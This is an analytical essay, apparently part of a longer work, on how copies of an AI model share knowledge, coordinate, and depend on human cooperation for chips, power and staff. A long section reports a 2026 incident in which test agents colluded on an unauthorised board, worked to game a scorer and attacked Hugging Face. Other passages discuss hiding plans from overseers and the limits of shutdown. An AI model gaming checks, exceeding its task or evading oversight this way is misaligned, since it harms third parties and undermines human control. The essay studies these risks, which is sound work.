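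If copies could learn without forgetting, those that learned separately would gradually become different models. One way to handle this, based on DiLoCo, would be for each copy to learn alone for a day and for all of them to average their changes overnight. But DiLoCo's copies were learning to predict text, where the right answer is always the next token in the text. A copy that has spent a day negotiating may not know whether it got a good price, and if it draws the wrong lesson, averaging passes a little of that mistake to every other copy. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of fast, reliable feedback a possible bottleneck for AI progress in general.

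### Notes and skill files

Until copies can learn on the job, they have to share new lessons mostly in writing. An agent can add notes to a shared store that other agents search. It can also write a skill file, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with short programs, that other agents load when they do the same kind of task. The copy that worked out how to deal with the supplier could write a paragraph explaining how, and any copy that read it could use the trick on Monday afternoon.

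Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, the shared knowledge and tools that Grace credits for much of human power. A model with fixed weights can likewise do more when it has better notes, proofs and programs. They say that putting useful material in a model's context is a very potent way to improve its abilities, and that developers already do this widely.

This kind of sharing is much slower than Hinton's figures suggest. If a sentence carries 100 bits, as he estimates, and we assume it has 20 tokens, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second puts out 250 bits a second. That is about 15 times as fast as speech, but far below billions of bits a second. The copies' main advantage is in reading, because a model can read a book in seconds that would take a person seven hours, and thousands of copies can read the same note at once.

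Notes also take up room in each copy's cache, unless the copies all start with identical notes and can share a cache. A skill stored in the weights doesn't increase the memory each extra copy needs. Copies can keep their notes short and look up the rest, but that only works if they search for the right things.

Most of what makes a person good at a job is hard to write down. A surgeon's notes help other surgeons far more than they help a lawyer. Copies of an AI can pass on what they learn more easily than people can, because the writer and the reader have the same training and a short hint may be enough. But if a task needs an ability that the shared weights lack, a note probably won't supply it.

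Developers can add what the notes contain to a model's weights by training its next version on them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, improved in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its network would have chosen, then trained the network to choose them. The results are less reliable when, unlike in a game, nobody can check the outcome. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse.

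Another drawback of notes, for an AI seeking power, is that people can read them. An overseer who finds a plan in a shared notebook can act on it. Nobody can yet reliably read a plan from weight changes, but copies don't decide when their weights change. A group of copies that wanted to share something without their operator's help would therefore have to put it in writing or some other output.

### Merging models that trained apart

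Averaging works in training because the copies start identical and remain similar. Developers sometimes try to merge separately trained models to combine their skills without training one model on everything. This can fail even when the models have the same design.

Suppose one copy of a model learns French law, another learns chess, and the two are merged by averaging their weights. If learning French law raises one weight by 0.4 and learning chess lowers the same weight by 0.4, the average change is zero, so the merged model loses that part of both skills. The conflict may be slight if the two skills depend mostly on different weights, but nobody designed the model to keep the skills separate.

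Models that never shared a starting point have a more basic problem. Imagine two tiny networks that each have one unit for recognising cats and another for recognising dogs. The first unit responds to cats in one network and to dogs in the other. Both networks work well, but after averaging, both units respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the merged network can't tell cats from dogs.

If two models have different designs, their weights don't correspond, so they can't be averaged. One model can still learn from the other by reading its text or training on its outputs, which resembles the slow method that Hinton associates with brains. Models from different companies therefore can't pool what they learn the way copies of a single model can, and usually neither can one company's old and new models. A large population of AIs would be divided into families whose members easily share what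 they learn with each other, and one of those families could be much larger than the rest.

### Learning from another copy's records

Operators can save everything a copy reads and writes and use the record to train other copies. Genewein and colleagues warn, based on 2021 work by Ortega and others, that such records may not be enough for learning to make decisions.

Suppose a building has four possible door codes and changes the code at random every day. Each morning a guard reads the code on a slip of paper, types it and walks in. The record shows only the typing and the door opening, so every code in it works. A model trained on this record learns to type one of the four codes and predict that the door will open, but it will be right only a quarter of the time. It learns that typing any of the codes opens the door, when the guard got in by knowing the right one. After typing a wrong code,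 the model may even carry on as if it were already inside.

This should be less of a problem between copies than between a copy and a person. A saved session can include everything the original copy saw, including the slip of paper. But it can't include what would have happened if the copy had acted differently. If the copy that dealt with the supplier always refused three times, another copy can't learn from the record whether two refusals would have been enough, and would have to try it.

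### Lawrence's case for the narrow channel

Sharing more may not always be an advantage. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. He defines an "embodiment factor" as how much a mind can process divided by the rate at which it can receive and send information. The factor is high for people, so to predict one another and communicate, they have to build detailed models of the world and summarize them in a few good concepts. A machine that can send everything has less need to work out what matters, and Lawrence thinks it may never learn to do so.

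Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models at least some grasp of human concepts. The models don't have to invent the idea of a contract or a force, because people have already invented these ideas and written about them. Genewein and colleagues don't regard this as settled, because using existing concepts may be easier than finding new ones. They doubt that a model trained on an equally large amount of text from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. Even if each AI has that limit, they think a large group might still go far beyond human level.

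Lawrence's argument also applies less to copies at work than to copies in training. At work they share information mostly through text, so, like people, they have to decide what is worth writing down. A shortage of new concepts could stop an AI from inventing a weapon that depended on unknown physics, but it would be much less of a handicap to one seeking power through politics, finance or computer crime, where people worked out most of the useful ideas long ago.

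## Estimating what many copies achieve together

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes and try the same ideas first. A company that can run 104,000 copies therefore gets less than the work of 104,000 independent experts. When a question calls for judgment, 1,000 copies may be worth only about five independent advisers. In research, 104,000 copies might make progress a few hundred times faster than one copy. Both estimates use numbers that nobody has measured well and assume that the copies work towards the same goal.

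### Correlated errors

Suppose a ruler asks 1,000 advisers to forecast a party's share of the vote, and each is typically wrong by ten percentage points. If their mistakes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average forecast is typically wrong by 0.3 points. But if all the advisers rely on the same misleading poll, averaging can't remove the error it causes.

Let *n* be the number of advisers, σ² the variance of each one's error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two advisers (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Then

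- the variance of the average forecast is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n,
- the variance for *m* independent advisers would be σ²/m, and
- the two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

So *m* is the effective number of independent advisers. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. Their average forecast would typically be wrong by 4.5 points. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so adding another 103,000 copies would make almost no difference.

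| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 104,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 104,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true correlation surely varies by question. Human advisers make correlated errors too if they went to the same universities and read the same newspapers. But copies of a model have had exactly the same training, so their errors are probably more alike.

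Agents that act alike can get less done together even when no single choice is a mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of nine agents could send a job to resource A, send it to resource B, or wait. A group could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The experimenters showed all nine agents the same record of past successes and, in some groups, the same number. With a model called Sol, all nine agents chose A in 17 of 24 such groups, and each of those 17 groups completed six jobs. In the other seven groups, at most two agents chose A, and each group completed two to four jobs.

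The experimenters then gave the nine agents in each group different numbers. The overall share of agents choosing A hardly changed, but nine of the 24 groups now had the right mix and completed all eight jobs. An operator can therefore easily make copies act differently. That helps when a group needs variety, but it won't correct a false belief that all the copies learned in training.

Correlated errors matter less when someone can easily check the answers, because only one copy needs to solve each problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. One copy solves eight of the 100 problems on average. If 50 copies try every problem, they solve almost 80 between them, but even 104,000 copies can't solve more than 80.

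Breaking into a computer system is work of this kind, because only one copy has to find a way in. Judging whether an army would support a coup is different, because nobody can check the answer beforehand and all the copies could be wrong together. Opponents can also exploit the copies' shared weights, since a lie that fools one copy will probably fool many others.

### Diminishing returns in research

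Economists who study growth often assume that multiplying the number of researchers by *n* multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, as Solomonoff assumed in 1985. λ is usually lower, because researchers sometimes make the same discovery independently and often have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers.

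| λ | Gain from 104,000 copies instead of one | Gain from 15 times as many copies | Increase in copies needed to match 15 times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 100 | 3.0 | 870 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 3.9 | 225 |
| 0.7 | 3,250 | 6.7 | 48 |
| 1 | 104,000 | 15 | 15 |

One copy working alone is a poor baseline, because people also do research in large numbers. If a field has 10,000 researchers and λ is 0.5, then 104,000 copies that were as able and as fast as those researchers would make progress only 3.2 times as quickly as the field. If each copy also worked five times as fast as a person, they would make progress 16 times as quickly. That would be an enormous change for any science, but it is far smaller than one might expect from the number of copies.

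Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends lasted ten years, the number of copies could grow by a factor larger than the world's population. If λ = 0.5 in the formula, ten billion times as many copies would make progress 100,000 times faster. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can say definitively how abilities will grow with effective compute. Abilities might grow in proportion to it, or each further step might take many times more computing power than the last.

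### Why speed beats numbers

If every copy works 15 times faster, a result that would have taken a year arrives after three and a half weeks, when the other copies can start building on it. The whole research programme runs 15 times faster, whatever the value of λ. If an operator instead runs 15 times as many copies, each result still takes a year, and some of the extra copies repeat work others are already doing. With λ = 0.5, the operator would need 225 times as many copies to match the gain from speed.

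However, this assumes the copies never wait for people or experiments. If waiting takes a fifth of the original time, thinking 15 times faster makes the project only 3.9 times faster. That is about what the operator would get from 15 times as many copies with λ = 0.5.

At Anthropic's prices, the same money buys either one copy running at 2.5 times the usual speed or five ordinary copies. Five copies multiply progress by 5^λ, which equals 2.5 when λ is 0.57. The single fast copy is the better purchase for research if λ is lower than that.

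### The evidence for λ

The values from 0.4 to 0.7 are assumptions, and for 104,000 copies the highest value gives 32 times as much progress as the lowest. Economists can compare the growth of a research workforce with the progress it made. But when progress slows, they can't easily tell from historical totals how much of the slowdown comes from duplicated work and how much from the remaining problems being harder.

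It is also unclear how well a value for people would apply to copies. Copies might duplicate more work than people do, because they are all likely to think of the same idea first. But they can read each other's notes in seconds, and an operator can tell each one exactly what to work on.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives a very rough estimate from an early commercial system. A lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, which carry out parts of it at the same time. The lead used Claude Opus 4, and the subagents used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal test of research questions, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single copy of Opus 4. In one example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

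Anthropic reports that single agents typically use four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If 3.75 times the work gave 1.9 times the result, λ would be about 0.49. But a test score doesn't measure the rate of scientific progress, the token figures are averages from general use, and Anthropic built the system for questions that divide easily.

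The company also found that the amount of text the agents wrote explained 80% of the variation in scores on another test, which involved finding obscure facts online. This suggests that teams did well largely because they did more work, though better models also helped a lot. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Some teams have achieved far more than this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that a large number of OpenAI's agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. Their solution is good evidence that large teams can work, but we can't calculate λ from it without knowing how long a tenth as many agents would have taken.

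### Teams with a fixed budget

A team of agents can look better than it is because it uses more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams of up to four the same total budget. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Some teams worked under a lead agent, some debated as equals and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers without comparing them.

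| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best type of team, relative to a single agent | Worst type of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

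On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news or operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents, then used much of its budget on messages.

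Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. So teams may be useful less often as models improve, at least for today's tasks. Agents working separately had an average success rate of 37%, compared with 47% for single agents, partly because they repeated each other's errors without correction.

These results don't directly show what 104,000 copies could do. An operator who starts more copies normally adds computing power, while Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount. Their experiment measures the loss from dividing up work, and four agents are too few to show how that loss grows as agents are added.

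*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents on building web applications. Its title refers to a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a team of 50 might still finish sooner or produce a better application.

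Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk to each other, and 104,000 agents form 5.4 billion. A large group therefore needs a hierarchy. If each lead could direct eight others, 104,000 working copies would need about 15,000 leads in six layers. Armies and large companies have similar structures, where passing messages between layers causes delays and misunderstandings.

### Work that no copy feels responsible for

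A team can also neglect something that each of its members would have taken care of alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

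With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the last two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one copy is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

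Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from how the agents divided responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviours explained the results of the news task less well.

Reviewing each other's work and using a group chat did not reliably help the agents. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer authority to change any part of the system. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their records.

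A group of copies trying to gain power could fail in the same way, with each doing its own part and none checking whether the whole plan still made sense. But the group could also use the same remedy, since a copy can appoint a leader and write a plan as easily as a human manager can.

### Copies with different interests

People in an organisation compete for pay and promotion, and they have families and lives outside work. Copies of a model need not have such competing interests, which is why Bostrom expected a "copy clan" to avoid the quarrels of human groups. But this depends on the copies' goals. Copies that share the goal of getting a particular law passed have no reason to compete for credit. If each copy's goal is for its own client to win, though, two copies with identical weights can end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

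This can cause trouble even when the copies aren't enemies. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents different users whose requests competed for a shared resource. In one set of tests, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each agent had information about how important its own user's jobs were. The scores below give the value of the completed jobs relative to the best possible result for the group.

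| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Agents in larger teams were more likely to do nothing at all. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per test. Opus 5 never did this. Groups usually scored higher in tests with such interference than in other tests of the same scenario, so the interfering agents may have been making up for the lack of a leader.

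In other tests, agents arranged shared meals and trips. In 65% to 77% of these tests, at least one agent worked against another user's request, for instance by removing a dish that someone had asked for. Poor communication was part of the problem. Agents nearly always sent the important message to the agent about to place the order, but in about a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it.

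Most of these problems had fairly simple fixes. Adding a leader told to prioritize the most valuable jobs helped teams of four and eight do better than the single agent. In simulated clinics with 17 to 52 agents, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent. So identical weights don't guarantee cooperation, but copies with different users can work together well if someone sets clear rules. A group acting without its operators' approval would have to agree on such rules by itself.

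### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents did organise themselves in this way during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some found a way to communicate and later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, examine the records.

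According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

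The agents were trying to pass the test. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, which METR found mattered more to them than stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

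The copies could have passed the test without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They didn't rely on it because a paper about the test had led them to think the scorer would check how they got their answers. In an example of correlated error, hundreds of copies spent days working around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

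### How well the agents cooperated

Some agents became leaders without any person appointing them. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents agreed on words for claiming a task or telling others to stop, though they still duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict. They also understood very short messages that would have confused an outsider, which METR suggests was because they had so much in common.

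Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. This is the best evidence so far that copies will make sacrifices for each other, but many of the sacrifices were small. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told some they had nothing to lose because their scores were already worthless. The agents also had good reason to cooperate, since one reliable trick would have helped all of them. In the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, by contrast, a gain for one user often meant a loss for another.

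Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. A human gang leader would rarely get so many strangers to help with a crime. But these agents had already chosen to stay on the board, and most of the tens of thousands in the test never used it. The version on the discussion site LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, also quotes one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

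METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because some of it may have distracted the agents from their goal. The agents still had no general way to fool the scorer when the period under investigation ended on 13 July.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which decided what they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR warns that Sol often made mistakes and may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The number of messages is probably more reliable than judgments about the agents' motives, although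 METR checked some of their written reasoning directly.

### The dispute over what it means

As Constantin reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), LeCun called the incident "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He was right about the environments, since OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and failed. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack.

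But the agents did not fully follow OpenAI's instructions, which required them to solve each task in a specified way and warned that other methods would fail. They discussed this rule at length and went to great trouble to get around it. The incident supports LeCun in one respect, since there is no sign that the agents wanted to dominate anyone. However, they sought access to other people's computers because it would help them pass a test, which is how critics of his argument expect a system without any drive for power to end up seeking it.

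One of the investigators drew a much more worrying conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might also be the last. The evidence that it was a major warning shot is strong, because hundreds of copies organised a serious attack in a few days without human direction. The claim that it might be the last is a prediction about future systems, which the records of this incident can't confirm.

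Ten months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) took a different view of such risks in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, not while they develop it. That gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They also argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design.

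The incident counts against the first of these arguments, because the main model involved was experimental and OpenAI was only testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is already using them, but then companies would need many of the same safeguards before release as after.

Events supported their argument about outside limits better. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But these limits took effect only after the agents had gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has also said that agents continued to break into its own systems after 13 July.

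## Checking whose cooperation an AI still needs

Hugging Face could lock the agents out because they were using its computers. Every human ruler has a similar weakness, because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI could change this by doing the work of the people who might have refused. But an AI also depends on people to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its data centres. Robots can't yet do most of that work, although they improved quickly in 2026.

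### Why rulers need other people

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people can govern so many. He argued that the governed always have more force, so rulers have only "opinion" to support them. By this he meant what people believe about their government. They may believe that it is useful to them, that the ruler has a right to power, or that owners have a right to their property.

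Even tyrants need this support. Hume thought a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Fear alone couldn't explain why the guards obeyed, because one man's strength "can reach but a small way". Anyone who feared the emperor was afraid of the other people who obeyed him. Hume's other example was the sultan of Egypt, whose guards were slave soldiers called mamluks. In 1250 the mamluks killed a sultan and took power.

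Hume's argument depends on one person's physical weakness. A ruler with thousands of armed robots wouldn't need the cooperation of thousands of guards, only that of the people or systems that control the robots.

### The size of the winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a mathematical theory around a similar idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their *Policy Failure and Political Survival* defines the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. These people come from a larger group, the selectorate, which has some say in choosing the leader.

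A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that everyone can use, such as roads and schools. If the leader needs 1,000 supporters, a government with $100 million to spend can give each of them $100,000. If the leader needs a million, each would get only $100, and a good road system would probably please them more. The theory therefore predicts better government where leaders need many supporters. In the late nineteenth century, Leopold II of Belgium needed wide support at home, but in the Congo he needed only his armed force and a few associates, and his rule there was notoriously brutal.

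The size of the selectorate affects how much a leader has to pay for loyalty. Let *R* be the government's revenue, *W* the number of people in the winning coalition and *S* the number in the selectorate. Suppose a challenger would spend all the revenue on a new coalition and choose its members at random. Then

- a current supporter has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where each member would receive R/W,
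- the supporter's expected income after switching sides is (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S, and
- matching that offer for every supporter costs the leader W × R/S.

With revenue of $100 million, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000, each supporter costs $1,000. The leader spends $1 million on loyalty and has $99 million left. With a coalition of 50,000, loyalty costs $50 million. (This version is simpler than the published theory. In particular, a real challenger can promise places to the people who help with the coup, which makes loyalty more expensive.)

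Other political scientists dispute the evidence. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) reports that the 2003 book's most important findings disappear when the statistical method is corrected. Coalition size had appeared to matter partly because it is closely related to how democratic a country is. The theory is therefore more useful for working out whose support a ruler needs than for predicting how well the ruler will govern.

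### Replacing the people who could refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power. They had plenty of soldiers on paper but needed enough of them to obey. Special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a ruler sends 1,000 soldiers to break up a protest and needs at least 700 of them to do it. The order fails if 301 refuse. The ruler then starts replacing soldiers with machines that always obey:

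| Machines | Soldiers left | Refusals needed to stop the order | Share of the remaining soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 301 | 30% |
| 300 | 700 | 301 | 43% |
| 500 | 500 | 301 | 60% |
| 650 | 350 | 301 | 86% |
| 700 | 300 | 301 | impossible |

The soldiers lose their power to stop the order while 300 of them are still in uniform. They probably lose it sooner in practice, because a soldier is more likely to refuse if most of the others seem ready to.

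The machines make the ruler dependent in new ways. If 20 engineers maintain all 700 of them, they may be able to stop the order from being carried out more easily than the soldiers could. And if every machine runs a copy of the same model, the copies will tend to obey or refuse together. The ruler then can't stay in power without that model, so the model has in effect joined the winning coalition.

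The same reasoning applies to officials and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The paper compares a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil. An oil state doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception, but it was already an established democracy when it found oil, so the comparison is more worrying for countries with weak institutions.

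### The mayors of the palace

Servants have sometimes run a state so completely that they could take its throne. The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, had a chief servant called the mayor of the palace. The mayors at first ran the royal household, but over time they also came to manage the king's lands, influence who received them and command armies.

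In 687 a mayor called Pippin of Herstal defeated a rival at the battle of Tertry and became the most powerful man in the kingdom. His son Charles Martel was so secure that after the king died in 737, Charles ruled without a king for the last four years of his own life. Charles's son, another Pippin, asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings with no power. According to the royal annals, Zachary replied that it was better to give the title to the man who had the power. Pippin became king in 751 and sent the last Merovingian to a monastery.

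The family didn't get the royal title until 64 years after Tertry. An earlier mayor from the family, Grimoald, had put his own son on the throne in the middle of the seventh century, but rivals captured and executed Grimoald. He apparently had enough power to make his son king but not enough support to survive the reaction, as Hume would have expected.

Alcuin of York, the best-known scholar at the court of Pippin's son Charlemagne, is much closer to the adviser in LeCun's argument. He taught the king and advised him on education and religion. He was probably cleverer than any of the mayors, but he had no army and owed his position to the king's favour. A mayor, by contrast, could help followers get land, and in return they fought for him. People who wanted something from the king often had to go through the mayor first. The office also stayed in one family for generations, so followers could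 expect to benefit from their loyalty for a long time.

An AI that drafts memos has an adviser's job, like Alcuin's at Charlemagne's court. An AI that approves payments, assigns staff, controls the door locks and decides which messages reach the chief executive has a job more like a mayor's. Moving an AI from the first job to the second requires only wider permissions, not a more intelligent model.

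This is one case, and most royal stewards never took a throne. The mayors' family also owned a lot of land before it controlled the palace, so its members were never just employees. An AI today owns nothing and has no followers who expect to inherit anything from it.

### What an AI depends on

People can refuse to help an AI by switching it off or by no longer supplying what it needs. Switching it off is much faster. The times below are rough and are measured from when somebody decides to act.

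| What the AI needs | Who could refuse | How fast refusal would work | What could replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, governments that control exports | Years, because existing chips keep working | Chips that other companies already own; more efficient models |
| Electricity | Power companies, data-centre operators | Immediately without backup; a day or two with generators | On-site power plants; data centres elsewhere |
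| Data-centre staff | Technicians, engineers, guards | Minutes if they switch the machines off; months or years if they only stop repairs | Remote management for some jobs; eventually robots |
| Money | Customers, investors, banks | Hours or days to freeze an account; months to lose most customers | Cryptocurrency; a person who holds the money |
| Legal permission | Legislators, regulators, courts | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Another country; a person or company that holds the licence |
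| Physical labour | Employees, contractors | Hours to weeks | Other workers; eventually robots |

Electricity is the easiest of these to cut off at a single site. By SemiAnalysis's figures, running 104,000 copies of DeepSeek's R1 at 50 tokens a second takes about 3,200 recent chips. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the copies need 6.4 megawatts in total, roughly what 5,000 American homes use. That is about 62 watts per copy. One power company could stop supplying the site, but many other places could supply the same amount.

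Money would be a weaker constraint. At SemiAnalysis' lower price of five cents an hour per copy, all 104,000 copies would cost about $46 million a year, which is less than many medium-sized companies spend. Copies of a leading model would cost much more, but could presumably earn more too.

A technicians' strike would work slowly. If a tenth of the chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, 3,200 chips would fall to 2,880 after one year and about 1,890 after five. The same technicians could stop all the copies at their site in minutes by turning off the machines. If chipmakers refused to make new chips, that wouldn't stop the existing copies, but it would limit how many more could run.

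The number of people who must refuse in order to block an AI depends on what it needs. A single operator can shut down a data centre. But if 99 out of 100 banks refuse to deal with an AI, the remaining bank may be enough. Similarly, an AI that needs a building contractor has to find only one. Copies also make any single shutdown less effective, because switching off one site doesn't affect copies that another company runs.

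Deciding to shut down an AI may take much longer than the shutdown itself. The more work people give an AI, the more they lose by refusing to run it. Turning off one that schedules a hospital's operations would disrupt the hospital, so its managers might want strong proof of danger before they agreed.

### What robots could do in November 2026

If robots could repair data centres, mine copper and build more robots, refusing to cooperate with an AI would give people much less power over it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model so far for turning images and instructions into robot movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order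 the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or how long they took.

General language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice sessions for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. New sessions then started with copies of those files, in rooms with different lighting and layouts.

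GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 sessions, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model got the robot to its goal in every walking session without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

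A real robot is harder to control than a simulated one. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

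Success rates like these are still too low for long jobs without human help. Suppose replacing a broken chip takes ten steps, from finding the right rack to reconnecting the cables. If each step works 96% of the time and the robot can't correct its mistakes, it completes the job 66% of the time. At 61% per step, it completes fewer than one job in 100. Robots that can notice a mistake and try again would do much better, if they hadn't broken anything.

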